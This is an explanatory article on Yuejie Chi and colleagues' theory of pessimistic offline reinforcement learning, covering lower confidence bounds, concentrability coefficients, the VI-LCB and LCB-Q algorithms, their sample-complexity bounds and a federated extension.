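# Yuejie Chi on pessimism and the sample complexity of offline reinforcement learning

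## Why is learning from a fixed dataset hard, and what does pessimism add?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a sequence of decisions in some environment, receives rewards, and looks for a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Its famous successes, in Go and in video games, came where the learner could play vast numbers of rounds and try whatever it liked. In offline (or "batch") reinforcement learning, the learner must find a good rule using only records that someone else collected, often for another purpose, without testing any actions itself.

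Yuejie Chi, who has held a chair in statistics and data science at Yale since July 2025 and was previously at Carnegie Mellon, studies how much data offline reinforcement learning needs. Two 2022 papers, both written with Gen Li, Laixi Shi, Yuxin Chen and Yuting Wei, form the core of this work. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) analyses algorithms that first estimate a model of the environment and then use it to plan. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses algorithms that learn the value of actions directly, without a model. Both papers are motivated by settings such as clinical trials and online advertising, where collecting new data is slow and expensive but old records are plentiful. Developers who train a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons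 face a similar problem.

### The basic model

The theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in one of S states and the learner picks one of A actions. In a clinical example, the state might be a patient's condition and the action a treatment. Taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Most of the results here concern the tabular case, where there are few enough states and actions to give each state-action pair its own entry in a table.

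A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from starting in s and following π. Its Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. The horizon is the number of steps that matter. An episodic problem stops after H steps. A discounted problem continues forever, but a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each reward is at most 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). This bound serves as the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

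At least one policy, π*, achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. Its Q-function obeys the Bellman equation, in which the maximum runs over the next action a′ and the sum over the next state s′:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

A learner who knew Q* would only have to pick the action with the highest Q* value in each state. Instead, the learner has N records of the form (state, action, next state). The policy that produced them, such as the prescribing habits of a hospital's doctors, is called the behaviour policy.

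The occupancy distribution d^π(s, a) measures how often a policy π visits each state-action pair. In the discounted setting, it is (1−γ) times the sum over t of γ^t times the probability that the pair occurs at step t, so the entries add up to 1. The occupancy of the optimal policy is d*, and the frequencies in the data are d^b. The goal is to find a policy whose value, averaged over the starting states, is within ε of the optimum. The sample complexity is the number of records needed to find such a policy with high probability.

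### Where the data mislead

In their tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) attribute the difficulty of offline learning to distribution shift and limited coverage. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the behaviour policy and the policy one wants to find. Suppose doctors have mostly given a strong drug late in an illness. A policy that gives it early would take patients through conditions that seldom appear in the records, even though the learner most needs data on what happens in them. Limited coverage means that some state-action pairs appear rarely or never in the dataset, and the learner cannot collect more data. Chi and colleagues remark that requiring data on every pair would be unrealistic, and also unnecessary because the task is to find one good policy rather than evaluate every policy.

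Sparse data make the learner's estimates noisy, and the noise does more harm because the learner picks the maximum of those estimates.

Suppose a problem has one state and two treatments, with rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset contains 1,000 trials of treatment A, with a mean reward of 0.6, and one trial of treatment B, with a reward of 1. Choosing the treatment with the higher average means choosing B. But if B's reward is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its single trial will give a reward of 1 in 30% of datasets, however many trials of A there are. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) analyze a similar case with normally distributed noise, where the better action has a true mean of 1 and accounts for every record but one, and the worse action has a mean of 0. They prove that picking the action with the higher average still loses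 at least 0.075 in expectation, however large the dataset grows.

The remedy is to subtract from each average a penalty that is larger when there are fewer data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for t gives a penalty of √(ln 20 / 2n). The penalty is about 0.04 for treatment A and 1.22 for treatment B, which lowers their scores to 0.56 and −0.22. B's score gives no information about its true mean, since rewards cannot be negative. The cautious rule picks A because its score is higher.

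Such a score is a lower confidence bound (LCB), meaning that the true mean is probably no lower. In this literature, pessimism means choosing the action with the highest lower bound. With many actions, the penalty must be somewhat larger for all the bounds to hold at once. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) therefore replace ln 20 with ln(2A/δ), where A is the number of actions and δ is the permitted failure probability.

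A short argument bounds the loss under this rule. Let b(a) be the penalty on action a, and suppose every action's true mean lies within b(a) of its observed average. The best action's true mean is then at most its score plus twice its penalty. The chosen action has a score at least as high as the best action's, and its true mean is no lower than its score. Its true mean therefore falls short of the best action's by at most twice the best action's penalty. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties for the other actions, so it doesn't grow when the records contain little data on them. If A is the better treatment, the loss in the example is below 0.1 even with the wider penalty.

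Pessimism can also reject the better treatment. In the same example, if treatment B's true average reward is 0.9, the cautious rule still picks A and gives up 0.3. The guarantee allows this loss because twice the penalty on B is more than the whole range of rewards. One trial of B is not enough to tell an excellent treatment from a lucky result. Pessimism favours the action with more data, which is sensible only if the people whose decisions were recorded were doing something reasonable.

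### From one decision to many

With many steps the danger grows. The Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions in the next state, so one inflated entry there raises the estimated value of every state that can lead to it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separated the resulting loss into parts. One comes from errors along the path of the optimal policy. They call it intrinsic uncertainty, and prove that no algorithm can remove it. Another comes from errors along the path of the learned policy, and it is worse than it looks. Each estimate taken alone may be right on average, but the learner chose its policy because the estimates along that path were high, so the policy and the errors are correlated. Jin and colleagues name this part spurious correlation. (A further term, optimisation error, does no harm when the policy simply takes the highest-scoring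 action.)

If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the estimation error, spurious correlation cannot add to the loss. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The bound for the two treatments is the one-step case of this result. Jin and colleagues did not need to assume that the data cover anything in particular, because the bound gets larger when the optimal policy leads to situations missing from the data.

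They cite several pessimistic algorithms from 2020 that already penalized poorly covered actions and performed well in experiments. Theoretical work over the next few months explained why this should work, and to what extent.

### Measuring coverage

To turn such a bound into a number of samples, one needs a measure of how well the data match the optimal policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues supplied the one that Chi's papers use, the single-policy concentrability coefficient:

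C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / d^b(s, a) over all state-action pairs

The table works it out for a small invented case.

| State-action pair | Visits by the optimal policy | Share of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Pair 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Pair 3 | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| All other pairs | 0% | 38% | 0 |

Here C* is 5. Pair 3 appears a fifth as often as it would if the optimal policy had produced the records, so the learner needs about five times as many records to see it the same number of times. The 38% of the data on other pairs doesn't help the learner, but it does no other harm. If pair 3 were missing from the data, C* would be infinite. A finite C* therefore requires only partial coverage, meaning that the data must include every pair the optimal policy visits but can omit the others.

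Earlier theory relied on a much stronger condition, which took the largest ratio over every possible policy as well as every pair. Suppose one of the "other pairs" makes up 0.1% of the data and some poor policy spends half its time there. The ratio for that policy is 500, and the older analyses would require more data because of it, although nobody wants to follow that policy. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) carried the single-policy condition over to problems with a fixed number of steps in *Policy Finetuning*, and they note that the stronger conditions often fail in practice.

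C* also links the two treatments to the general theory. If the counts reflect the underlying frequencies, C* is 1,001/1,000 when A is the better treatment and 1,001 when B is. In problems with a single decision, the loss of the LCB rule shrinks like √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor, so the same records are ample if A is better but far too few if B is. Applying the rule does not require C*, which can't be computed without knowing the optimal policy.

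Since both columns of frequencies sum to 100%, C* cannot be less than 1, and it equals 1 only when the data contain every pair exactly as often as the optimal policy visits it. In that case every recorded action is the right one, so the learner can ignore rewards and copy the actions, as a program copies an expert in imitation learning. Earlier work used separate methods for this case and for broad, exploratory data. Rashidinejad and colleagues built their framework to connect the two.

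They also found that pessimism is not always the best choice near the expert end. With a single state and C* below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the dataset. The probability of error from picking the most frequent action then falls exponentially with the number of records, far faster than the LCB rule's error. When C* is above 2, picking the most frequent action can fail completely. No single setting of the penalty is optimal both below and above 2. This conflict disappears in one-step problems with two or more states, where the LCB rule is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for every value of C*.

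### Why explorers should be optimists

A learner who can gather new data should be optimistic instead. The standard method, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, adds the margin of uncertainty to the average and picks the action with the highest total, called the upper confidence bound. With the margins used above, treatment A would score 0.64 and treatment B 2.22, so the learner tries B again. If B's true average reward is 0.3, its score will fall below A's after a dozen or so trials, and the learner will return to A having lost little. If B's true average reward is 0.9, the learner has found a better treatment. Optimism leads the learner to collect the data that correct its mistakes, whereas a pessimistic learner would keep choosing A and never find out whether B is better.

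An offline learner never gets that correction. An optimist would choose B based on one record, and the patients would bear the consequences. In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, switching from optimism to pessimism amounts to flipping the sign of the added term. Chi and colleagues caution in the tutorial that the resemblance is only formal, and that pessimism "works for drastically different reasons". Optimism guides data collection, whereas pessimism keeps the learner from making errors it cannot detect. The results of Rashidinejad and colleagues support this warning. In single-state problems, the optimistic rule is optimal for learners that can explore, but its pessimistic counterpart is not optimal across all offline datasets.

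Xie and colleagues studied a learner that has a decent reference policy and can also experiment. They found that combining offline learning with exploration does not, in the worst case, beat the better of the two approaches by more than constant and logarithmic factors. If C* is smaller than the number of actions, the learner can do no better than to collect data with the reference policy and apply a pessimistic offline method. If C* is larger, it may as well ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch.

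In the tutorial, Chi and colleagues credit pessimism with two provable benefits. The amount of data needed adjusts to the severity of the distribution shift, and the data only has to cover the region that the target policy reaches. They particularly emphasize the "sample-starved" regime, in which the environment has far more unknowns than the dataset has records. Theory from 2021 was weakest in this regime. Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee for full MDPs required more data than their own lower bound, and Xie and colleagues closed the corresponding gap only for very small ε, and therefore only for very large datasets.

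## How much data does model-based offline learning need?

Li and colleagues closed both gaps with an algorithm called value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB). Rashidinejad and colleagues had analysed an earlier version, but the new one reuses every record in every round and bases its penalties on variance. With these two changes, the amount of data it needs matches the theoretical minimum up to constant and logarithmic factors. The final paper appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in February 2024.

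### The algorithm

In the discounted setting, VI-LCB has four steps.

1. For each state-action pair, count the records N(s, a) in which someone took action a in state s.
2. Estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) as the share of those records that end in state s′. If a pair has no records, give every next state the probability 1/S.
3. Start with Q(s, a) = 0 everywhere and apply the update below again and again. V(s′) stands for the largest current Q value in state s′, and b is the penalty.
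4. After about log(N/(1−γ))/(1−γ) rounds, stop and pick the action with the highest Q value in each state.

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − b(s, a; V), 0 }

Without the penalty, this is ordinary value iteration on the estimated model. With γ = 0.99 and 200 million records it takes about 2,400 rounds. The penalty is

b(s, a; V) = min{ max{ √(c·L·Var(V)/N(s, a)), 2c·L/((1−γ)N(s, a)) }, 1/(1−γ) } + 5/N

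Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities. L is log(N/((1−γ)δ)), where δ controls the failure probability, and c is a constant. The first term inside the maximum matters most when a pair has many records. The second guards against a variance estimate that is small only because the pair has few records. The cap is there because no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). The last term accounts for the small error from stopping after finitely many rounds.

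The penalty depends on V, so it changes from round to round, and convergence is not obvious. Raising the value of one next state raises the estimated average but can also raise the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that, when γ is at least 1/2, the average always rises at least as much as the penalty. Each round therefore shrinks the distance to a unique solution by a factor of γ, as in ordinary value iteration.

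### Why variance makes a better penalty

The penalty in the two-treatment example came from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible outcomes. For next-state values that range is 1/(1−γ), so a Hoeffding penalty is proportional to √(L/N(s, a))/(1−γ) for every state-action pair. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance instead. Suppose γ is 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 60 or a state worth 62, the standard deviation is 1, and the leading term of the Bernstein penalty is about a hundredth of the Hoeffding penalty.

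Some actions have widely varying outcomes, but the actions along one path cannot all do so. Under a fixed policy, the variance of the total reward in an H-step episode is the sum of the next-value variances at each step. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, and the average variance per step is at most H/4. A Hoeffding penalty allows for a variance of order H² at every step. Accounting for this difference reduces the required sample size by a factor of H, or 1/(1−γ) in the discounted setting.

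### The bounds

Up to constants and logarithms, VI-LCB finds a policy within ε of the optimum, with high probability, from

- S·C*_clipped / ((1−γ)³ε²) records in the discounted setting, and
- H⁴·S·C*_clipped / ε² records in the episodic setting, which is H³·S·C*_clipped / ε² complete episodes.

The episodic bound has an extra power of the horizon H because the transition probabilities may differ at every step, so the learner must estimate H models.

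C*_clipped, the clipped concentrability coefficient, is a refinement of C*:

C*_clipped = the largest value of min{d*(s, a), 1/S} / d^b(s, a) over all state-action pairs

Because of the cap at 1/S, a pair that the optimal policy visits constantly does not need a matching share of the data. If the invented example in the previous section has 100 states, the cap is 1%. The three ratios then fall from 1.5, 1.5 and 5 to 0.025, 0.05 and 0.5, so C*_clipped is 0.5, while C* is 5. C*_clipped can fall almost to 1/S, which cancels the factor S in the bound. Li and colleagues warn that this requires the optimal policy to spend nearly all its time in a few states, and that real data often lack this structure. Both bounds also hold with C* in place of C*_clipped.

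No algorithm can do better in the worst case. The proof for the discounted setting uses two problems. In both, state 0 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 1 gives at most 1/2, so the learner does best by staying in state 0. One of the two actions in state 0 is slightly more likely to keep the learner there, and the problems differ only in which action it is. The two probabilities are close to γ and differ by about 28(1−γ)²ε, so choosing the wrong action lowers the value by more than 2ε.

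Finding the better action is like telling apart two biased coins. If their biases differ by Δ and each flip has variance v, this takes about v/Δ² flips. Here v is about 1−γ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) visits to state 0. A share of order 1/(S·C*_clipped) of the records come from that state, and dividing the required visits by this share gives the bound on the number of records. With fewer records, every algorithm fails on at least one of the two problems with probability at least 1/8. For the episodic setting, Li and colleagues use a family of at least e^(H/8) problems in which the better action varies from step to step.

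### Comparison with earlier results

The table compares the earlier guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms. Variance reduction first computes a good reference estimate and then uses more data to correct it.

| Setting and method | Records needed | Burn-in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, Rashidinejad and colleagues | SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | Never optimal |
| Discounted, variance-reduced Q-learning | SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) + SC*/((1−γ)⁴ε) | SC*/(1−γ)⁵ |
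| Discounted, Li and colleagues | SC*_clipped/((1−γ)³ε²) | None |
| Episodic, Xie and colleagues, Hoeffding penalty | H⁶SC*/ε² | Never optimal |
| Episodic, Xie and colleagues, variance-reduced | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5·SC*/ε | H⁹SC* |
| Episodic, Shi and colleagues, variance-reduced Q-learning | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | H⁶SC* |
| Episodic, Li and colleagues | H⁴SC*_clipped/ε² | None |

The burn-in cost is the sample size at which a guarantee becomes optimal. In the variance-reduced bound of Xie and colleagues, the second term exceeds the first unless ε is at most H^−2.5. Substituting that value into the first term gives a burn-in cost of H⁹SC*. With H = 100 steps, the method is provably optimal only for errors of at most 1/100,000.

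Suppose a discounted problem has S = 100, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, and the target is ε = 1, or 1% of the largest possible value. The formula for VI-LCB gives 200 × 100³, or 2 × 10⁸ records. The bound for variance-reduced Q-learning gives about 2 × 10¹⁰, a hundred times as many. Its burn-in sample size is 200 × 100⁵, or 2 × 10¹², but the method does not need that many records to reach an error of 1.

*Achieving the Asymptotically Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) reaches the same (1−γ)⁻³ rate by planning against the worst model in a set of plausible ones. The guarantee is only asymptotically optimal, so the burn-in cost remains.

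These formulas describe how the required data grow, but they can't be used to decide how many records to collect. In their proof, Li and colleagues take c to be at least 144 and multiply the sample size by 21,000c, which is at least about 3 million. With the logarithm included and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ records for the worked case. The lower bound has a constant of 1/25,088, so the two theorems differ by a factor of about 8 × 10¹⁰ even before the logarithm, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between them. Li and colleagues describe these constants as conservative. With the constants they give, the episodic lower bound applies only to errors below H/16,384.

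The bounds are also worst-case bounds, set by the hardest problem in each class. For episodic problems, Li and colleagues derive a second guarantee whose main term depends on the variance of the next state's value at each step along the optimal policy's path. If the optimal actions have deterministic outcomes, that term is zero and the error falls faster as data accumulate.

### Why the bound holds

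As in the previous section, if the penalties are large enough, the loss is at most twice their sum along the optimal policy's path. In the discounted setting, this bound is 2/(1−γ) times the average penalty, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the optimal policy visits it.

It is hard to prove that the penalties are large enough because VI-LCB reuses its data. Bernstein's inequality applies to a value function chosen independently of the records, but VI-LCB computes both P̂ and V from the same records. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fresh batch in each round, which made each batch smaller by a factor of about 1/(1−γ).

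Li and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument instead. For a given state s, they imagine a copy of the estimated model in which every action in s leads back to s and gives a fixed reward u. The copy uses no records of what happened after s, so its value function is independent of them and Bernstein's inequality applies. For one particular u, the copy has the same value function as the original model. That u depends on the data, so the proof covers the range of possible rewards with a fine grid and shows that the inequality holds at every grid point at once. The grid point nearest to that u is close enough, and covering all the grid points increases the bound by only a logarithmic factor. The algorithm never computes the copies.

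The remaining steps explain the power of 3. Let B be the average penalty along the optimal policy's path and v the average next-value variance there. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the coverage condition implies that B is at most √(S·C*_clipped·v/N), and the argument about total variance implies that v is at most (1 + B)/(1−γ). Combining the two and solving for B gives √(S·C*_clipped/((1−γ)N)). Multiplying by 1/(1−γ) gives a bound on the loss, and setting that bound equal to ε gives the sample size. There is no burn-in cost because when N is too small for these approximations, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, 1/(1−γ), and so holds trivially.

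Transitions within an episode are also not independent, because what happens at one step affects which states appear later. To handle this, Li and colleagues split the episodes into two halves. They use the second half only to count visits to each state at each step, and reduce each count by a safety margin. For each state and step, they then draw that many transitions at random from the first half, and run VI-LCB on the result. The number of transitions no longer depends on their outcomes, so the proof can treat them as independent. Xie and colleagues split their data into H parts, which increased the amount of data needed by a factor of H. Li and colleagues think even the split into two is probably unnecessary. It can also waste data in practice. With 51 states, 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the safety margin discards all of a state's transitions at any step where it has fewer than about 1,150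 visits.

The theorems imply that the required sample size can be much smaller than the number of transition probabilities in a full model, which is about S²A. VI-LCB can therefore find a good policy even when most of its estimated probabilities are wrong. It uses them only to compute the average value of the next state. If an action can lead to a million different states, a thousand records will leave nearly all the estimated probabilities at zero, but they can still give a good estimate of that average. The estimates also need to be accurate only for the actions the optimal policy takes. In the worked case, ignoring constants, the required sample size falls below S²A only if S·A exceeds 2 million, so this result applies to very large problems or loose accuracy targets.

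### Coverage cannot be checked from the data

You can run VI-LCB without knowing C*_clipped, but you need its value to judge whether a dataset is large enough. Li and colleagues use a two-step example to show that this value cannot in general be determined from the data.

The first step has one state and two actions. The second step has a good state, which pays 1, and a bad state, which pays 0. Action 0 leads to each with probability 1/2, and action 1 leads to the bad state with an unknown probability p. The dataset has K episodes, and the behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 1/K. If p is above 1/2, action 0 is optimal and C*_clipped is barely above 1. If p is below 1/2, action 1 is optimal and C*_clipped is K. The probability that action 1 never appears in the dataset is (1 − 1/K)^K, which is about 1/e, or 37%, for large K. When action 1 never appears, the data look the same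 whether coverage is nearly perfect or very poor. Collecting more episodes doesn't help if action 1 becomes rarer in proportion.

The proof still gives a weaker guarantee that holds regardless of coverage. With high probability, the pessimistic estimate V is no higher than the true value of the learned policy. A user therefore has a lower bound on how well the policy will perform, though it may be too low to be useful. The user cannot, in general, get an upper bound on how much better some other policy would have been.

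### The gambler's problem

Li and colleagues compared VI-LCB with ordinary value iteration on a standard exercise in which a gambler bets on coin flips that come up heads 45% of the time. The 51 states are the gambler's possible balances, from 0 to 50 dollars. The game ends when the gambler reaches 50 dollars, goes broke or has made 100 bets, and only reaching 50 dollars earns a reward. They averaged the results over 10 trials.

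With a sample size of 50, VI-LCB came closer to the optimum from every starting balance. It also did better at every sample size from 54 to 22,026, with the largest advantage when data were scarce. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted slope of its error against the sample size was −0.502, close to the −0.5 that the theorem predicts.

This is only limited support for the theory. The data covered all state-action pairs, so the experiment tests pessimism with scarce data but not with partial coverage. A rate of −0.5 is also common in statistical estimation. The slope shows only the effect of sample size, and the experiment did not vary the number of states, the horizon or the coverage.

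The penalty constant was also 0.05, whereas the episodic theorem requires at least 16. With 16, every penalty in the 50-sample test would have reached its cap of 100, so every estimated value would have been zero and the algorithm would have had no basis for choosing between actions. The experiment therefore supports using a variance-based penalty, but the theorem does not cover the version that performed well.

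### Assumptions and extensions

The theorems assume that the problem is tabular and that the learner knows the reward function. In the discounted setting, the records must be independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the episodic setting, the episodes must be independent of each other and come from a single behaviour policy. Hospital records could violate the last condition if doctors changed their habits as they learned from earlier patients.

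Later work has relaxed other parts of the set-up. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) studies policies that must still perform well when the environment differs from the one that produced the data. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) covers problems where the goal is to maximize long-run average reward. These problems have no discount factor to limit the horizon, so bounds that grow with 1/(1−γ) become useless.

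Zurek and colleagues refine VI-LCB by replacing the 1/(1−γ) in the penalty with the gap between the highest and lowest next-state values. On its own, this change would break convergence, because raising one unlikely state's value could increase the penalty by more than it increases the average. They therefore trim the highest values before computing the penalty and the average. The resulting loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, at a rate that depends only on the optimal policy, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound.

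They also found that long-run problems need a kind of coverage that C* doesn't measure. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives none, and each state has a "stay" action and a "leave" action that only occasionally works. The best policy stays in state 1 forever, so in the long run it never visits state 2. But if leaving state 1 is rare enough, the data may not show which action risks it, and the learner may choose the wrong one. It will then eventually end up in state 2, and without data from that state it may not know how to get back. No amount of data from state 1 solves this, but a limited amount from state 2 is enough, and that amount needs to grow only by a logarithmic factor as the target error shrinks. Like VI-LCB, the method is restricted to tabular problems.

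## What does pessimistic Q-learning achieve, and what helps when coverage falls short?

Unlike VI-LCB, model-free algorithms update their value estimates from each record without estimating a model of the environment. Chi and colleagues see this as an advantage where a realistic model is hard to build or the environment keeps changing. The best-known model-free algorithm is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. Shi and colleagues studied Q-learning in a 2022 paper and gave the first guarantees on sample size for a pessimistic, model-free method in the tabular setting.

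### From Q-learning to LCB-Q

In an episodic problem, Q-learning keeps a separate table of Q values for each step. Suppose a record has action a in state s, followed by reward r and next state s′. The algorithm moves the entry for that pair part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·[r + V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the current value estimate for the next step, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The pessimistic version, LCB-Q, subtracts a penalty from the target:

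Q(s, a) ← (1 − ηₙ)·Q(s, a) + ηₙ·[r + V(s′) − bₙ]

On the nth visit to a state-action pair at a given step, the learning rate ηₙ is (H+1)/(H+n) and the penalty bₙ is c·L·√(H³/n), where c is a constant and L is a logarithmic factor. With H = 10 and c and L set to 1, the penalty exceeds the largest possible total reward until the tenth visit and doesn't fall to 1 until the 1,000th. The algorithm reads the dataset once and never lowers V. If the newest Q values in a state are all lower than the old estimate, it keeps the old estimate and its action. Chen and colleagues present LCB-Q as the offline counterpart of Q-UCB, an optimistic algorithm for online learning.

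The learning rate explains the H³ in the penalty. All the tables start at zero, so the first targets for a pair rest on poor estimates of later rewards. A rate of 1/n would give these targets the same weight as later ones. The rate (H+1)/(H+n) favours recent targets. With H = 10, the latest tenth of the visits carries about two-thirds of the weight. Errors at one step then grow by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/H as they pass to the step before, or less than 3 over the whole episode. But with the weight concentrated on recent visits, n visits reduce noise only about as much as n/H equally weighted ones would. Since values range up to H, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about H·√(H/n), or √(H³/n).

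The order of the computation also simplifies part of the proof. When a record arrives, the value estimate in the target depends only on earlier episodes, so Shi and colleagues can use Freedman's inequality, which covers sequences where each term may depend on the past. They therefore don't need to split the data, a step used in the proof for VI-LCB in the episodic setting. As with VI-LCB, V is a lower bound on the current policy's value with high probability.

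The sample size follows from adding up the penalties. After K episodes, a pair has roughly K·d^b(s, a) visits at a given step, which is at least K·d*(s, a)/C*. Averaged over the states on the optimal policy's path, the penalty is at most about √(H³SC*/K), and H steps of it come to √(H⁵SC*/K). There are T = HK records in all, so LCB-Q finds a policy within ε of the optimum from about

H⁶SC* / ε² records.

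This sample requirement is a factor of H² above the theoretical minimum. One factor of H comes from favouring recent records, and the other comes from using a penalty based on the range of values instead of their variance.

### Variance reduction

Switching to a variance-based penalty would not remove both factors. The second algorithm, LCB-Q-Advantage, removes them by splitting the next state's value into two parts:

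V(s′) = V̄(s′) + [V(s′) − V̄(s′)]

The reference V̄ is an older value estimate that the algorithm holds fixed for a whole epoch, or batch of episodes. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before. Because the reference does not change, the algorithm can estimate its expected value from the whole of the preceding epoch, with equal weight on every record. The remainder does change, so the algorithm still has to favour recent records when estimating it, but the remainder becomes small as V and V̄ approach the optimal values. The update is

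Q̄(s, a) ← (1 − ηₙ)·Q̄(s, a) + ηₙ·[r + V(s′) − V̄(s′) + μ̄(s, a) − b̄]

where μ̄ is the average of the reference over next states. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the penalty b̄ is

(standard deviation of the reference + √H × standard deviation of the remainder) / √n

Suppose H is 100, the reference has a standard deviation of 10, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5. The bracket is then 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15, compared with √(100³) = 1,000 for LCB-Q.

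Early references are poor, so the algorithm also runs the ordinary LCB-Q update and keeps the largest of the two new estimates and the old one. This is safe because all three are lower bounds. The required number of records is

H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε

The first term matches the theoretical minimum. The second term dominates when ε is greater than 1/H, and the bound is then about Hε times the minimum. With H = 100, the total reward can reach 100, but the guarantee is optimal only for errors up to 0.01. At ε = 1, the bound is about a hundred times the minimum.

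### What good data are worth

Neither bound contains the number of actions, A, outside logarithms. A learner that starts with no data and explores needs at least about H⁴SA/ε² records in the worst case. Take a problem with 1,000 states, 1,000 actions and 10 steps, a dataset with C* = 2, and a target error of 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Method | Formula | Records |
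|---|---|---|
| Any online learner, at least | H⁴SA/ε² | 10¹² |
| LCB-Q | H⁶SC*/ε² | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| LCB-Q-Advantage | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | 4 × 10⁹ |
| VI-LCB | H⁴SC*/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |

LCB-Q-Advantage needs 250 times fewer records than the online minimum. But C* = 2 means that the behaviour policy already acted well much of the time, and the online learner starts without such records. If the behaviour policy had chosen among the 1,000 actions at random, C* would be at least 1,000 and LCB-Q-Advantage would no longer need fewer records.

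The model-free approach mainly saves computation. Both algorithms take time proportional to the number of records T, and memory proportional to T or SAH, whichever is smaller. In the example, a Q table for all ten steps has 10 million entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 10 billion, though a program that stores only the transitions in the data may need far fewer. LCB-Q-Advantage keeps about a dozen tables the size of the Q table.

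In exchange, the user gives up some statistical efficiency. VI-LCB has no burn-in requirement, and its bound uses the often smaller C*_clipped. So in theory the model-based method is the better choice if memory allows, especially when only moderate accuracy is needed. Shi and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the two methods compare in practice.

In *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022), Yuling Yan, Gen Li, Yuxin Chen and Jianqing Fan, working without Chi, study the discounted counterpart. They prove a bound of SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) for the basic algorithm and SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) with variance reduction, both for small enough ε. Their data form one long trajectory instead of independent records. The behaviour policy must stay fixed, and the influence of the trajectory's starting point must fade over time. How long that takes affects only the lower-order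 terms. Earlier guarantees for Q-learning on such data grew with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair, a problem that pessimism removes. For example, if a doctor never prescribes a harmful drug, μ_min is zero and the earlier guarantees give no finite bound, even though the doctor's records are good data to learn from.

### Pooling incomplete datasets

None of these algorithms has a useful guarantee when the data omit something the optimal policy does, because C* is then infinite. Sometimes another dataset contains what is missing. Suppose the optimal policy uses two treatments, each half the time, but one hospital has used only the first and another only the second. Neither hospital's records cover the policy on their own, but combined in equal amounts they cover it perfectly.

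Privacy rules may prevent the hospitals from merging their records. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Woo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces FedLCB-Q. In this algorithm, M agents keep their data and periodically send Q tables and visit counts to a central server. Each agent runs Q-learning without a penalty. The server averages the tables, giving less weight to agents with few recent visits to a state-action pair, and subtracts one penalty based on all agents' combined visits. Local penalties would lower the estimated value of a treatment that one hospital has never tried, even if another has used it thousands of times.

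The analysis assumes that all agents face the same environment and that their data jointly cover the optimal policy. It measures coverage by C*_avg, which is C*_clipped computed from the average of the agents' data distributions. Each agent then needs about

H⁷SC*_avg / (Mε²) records.

For a fixed C*_avg, doubling the number of agents halves the data each must contribute. Agents with irrelevant data don't bring this benefit. If only one of M agents covers a crucial state-action pair, averaging divides that pair's share of the data by M, so C*_avg rises by a factor of M and cancels the M in the bound.

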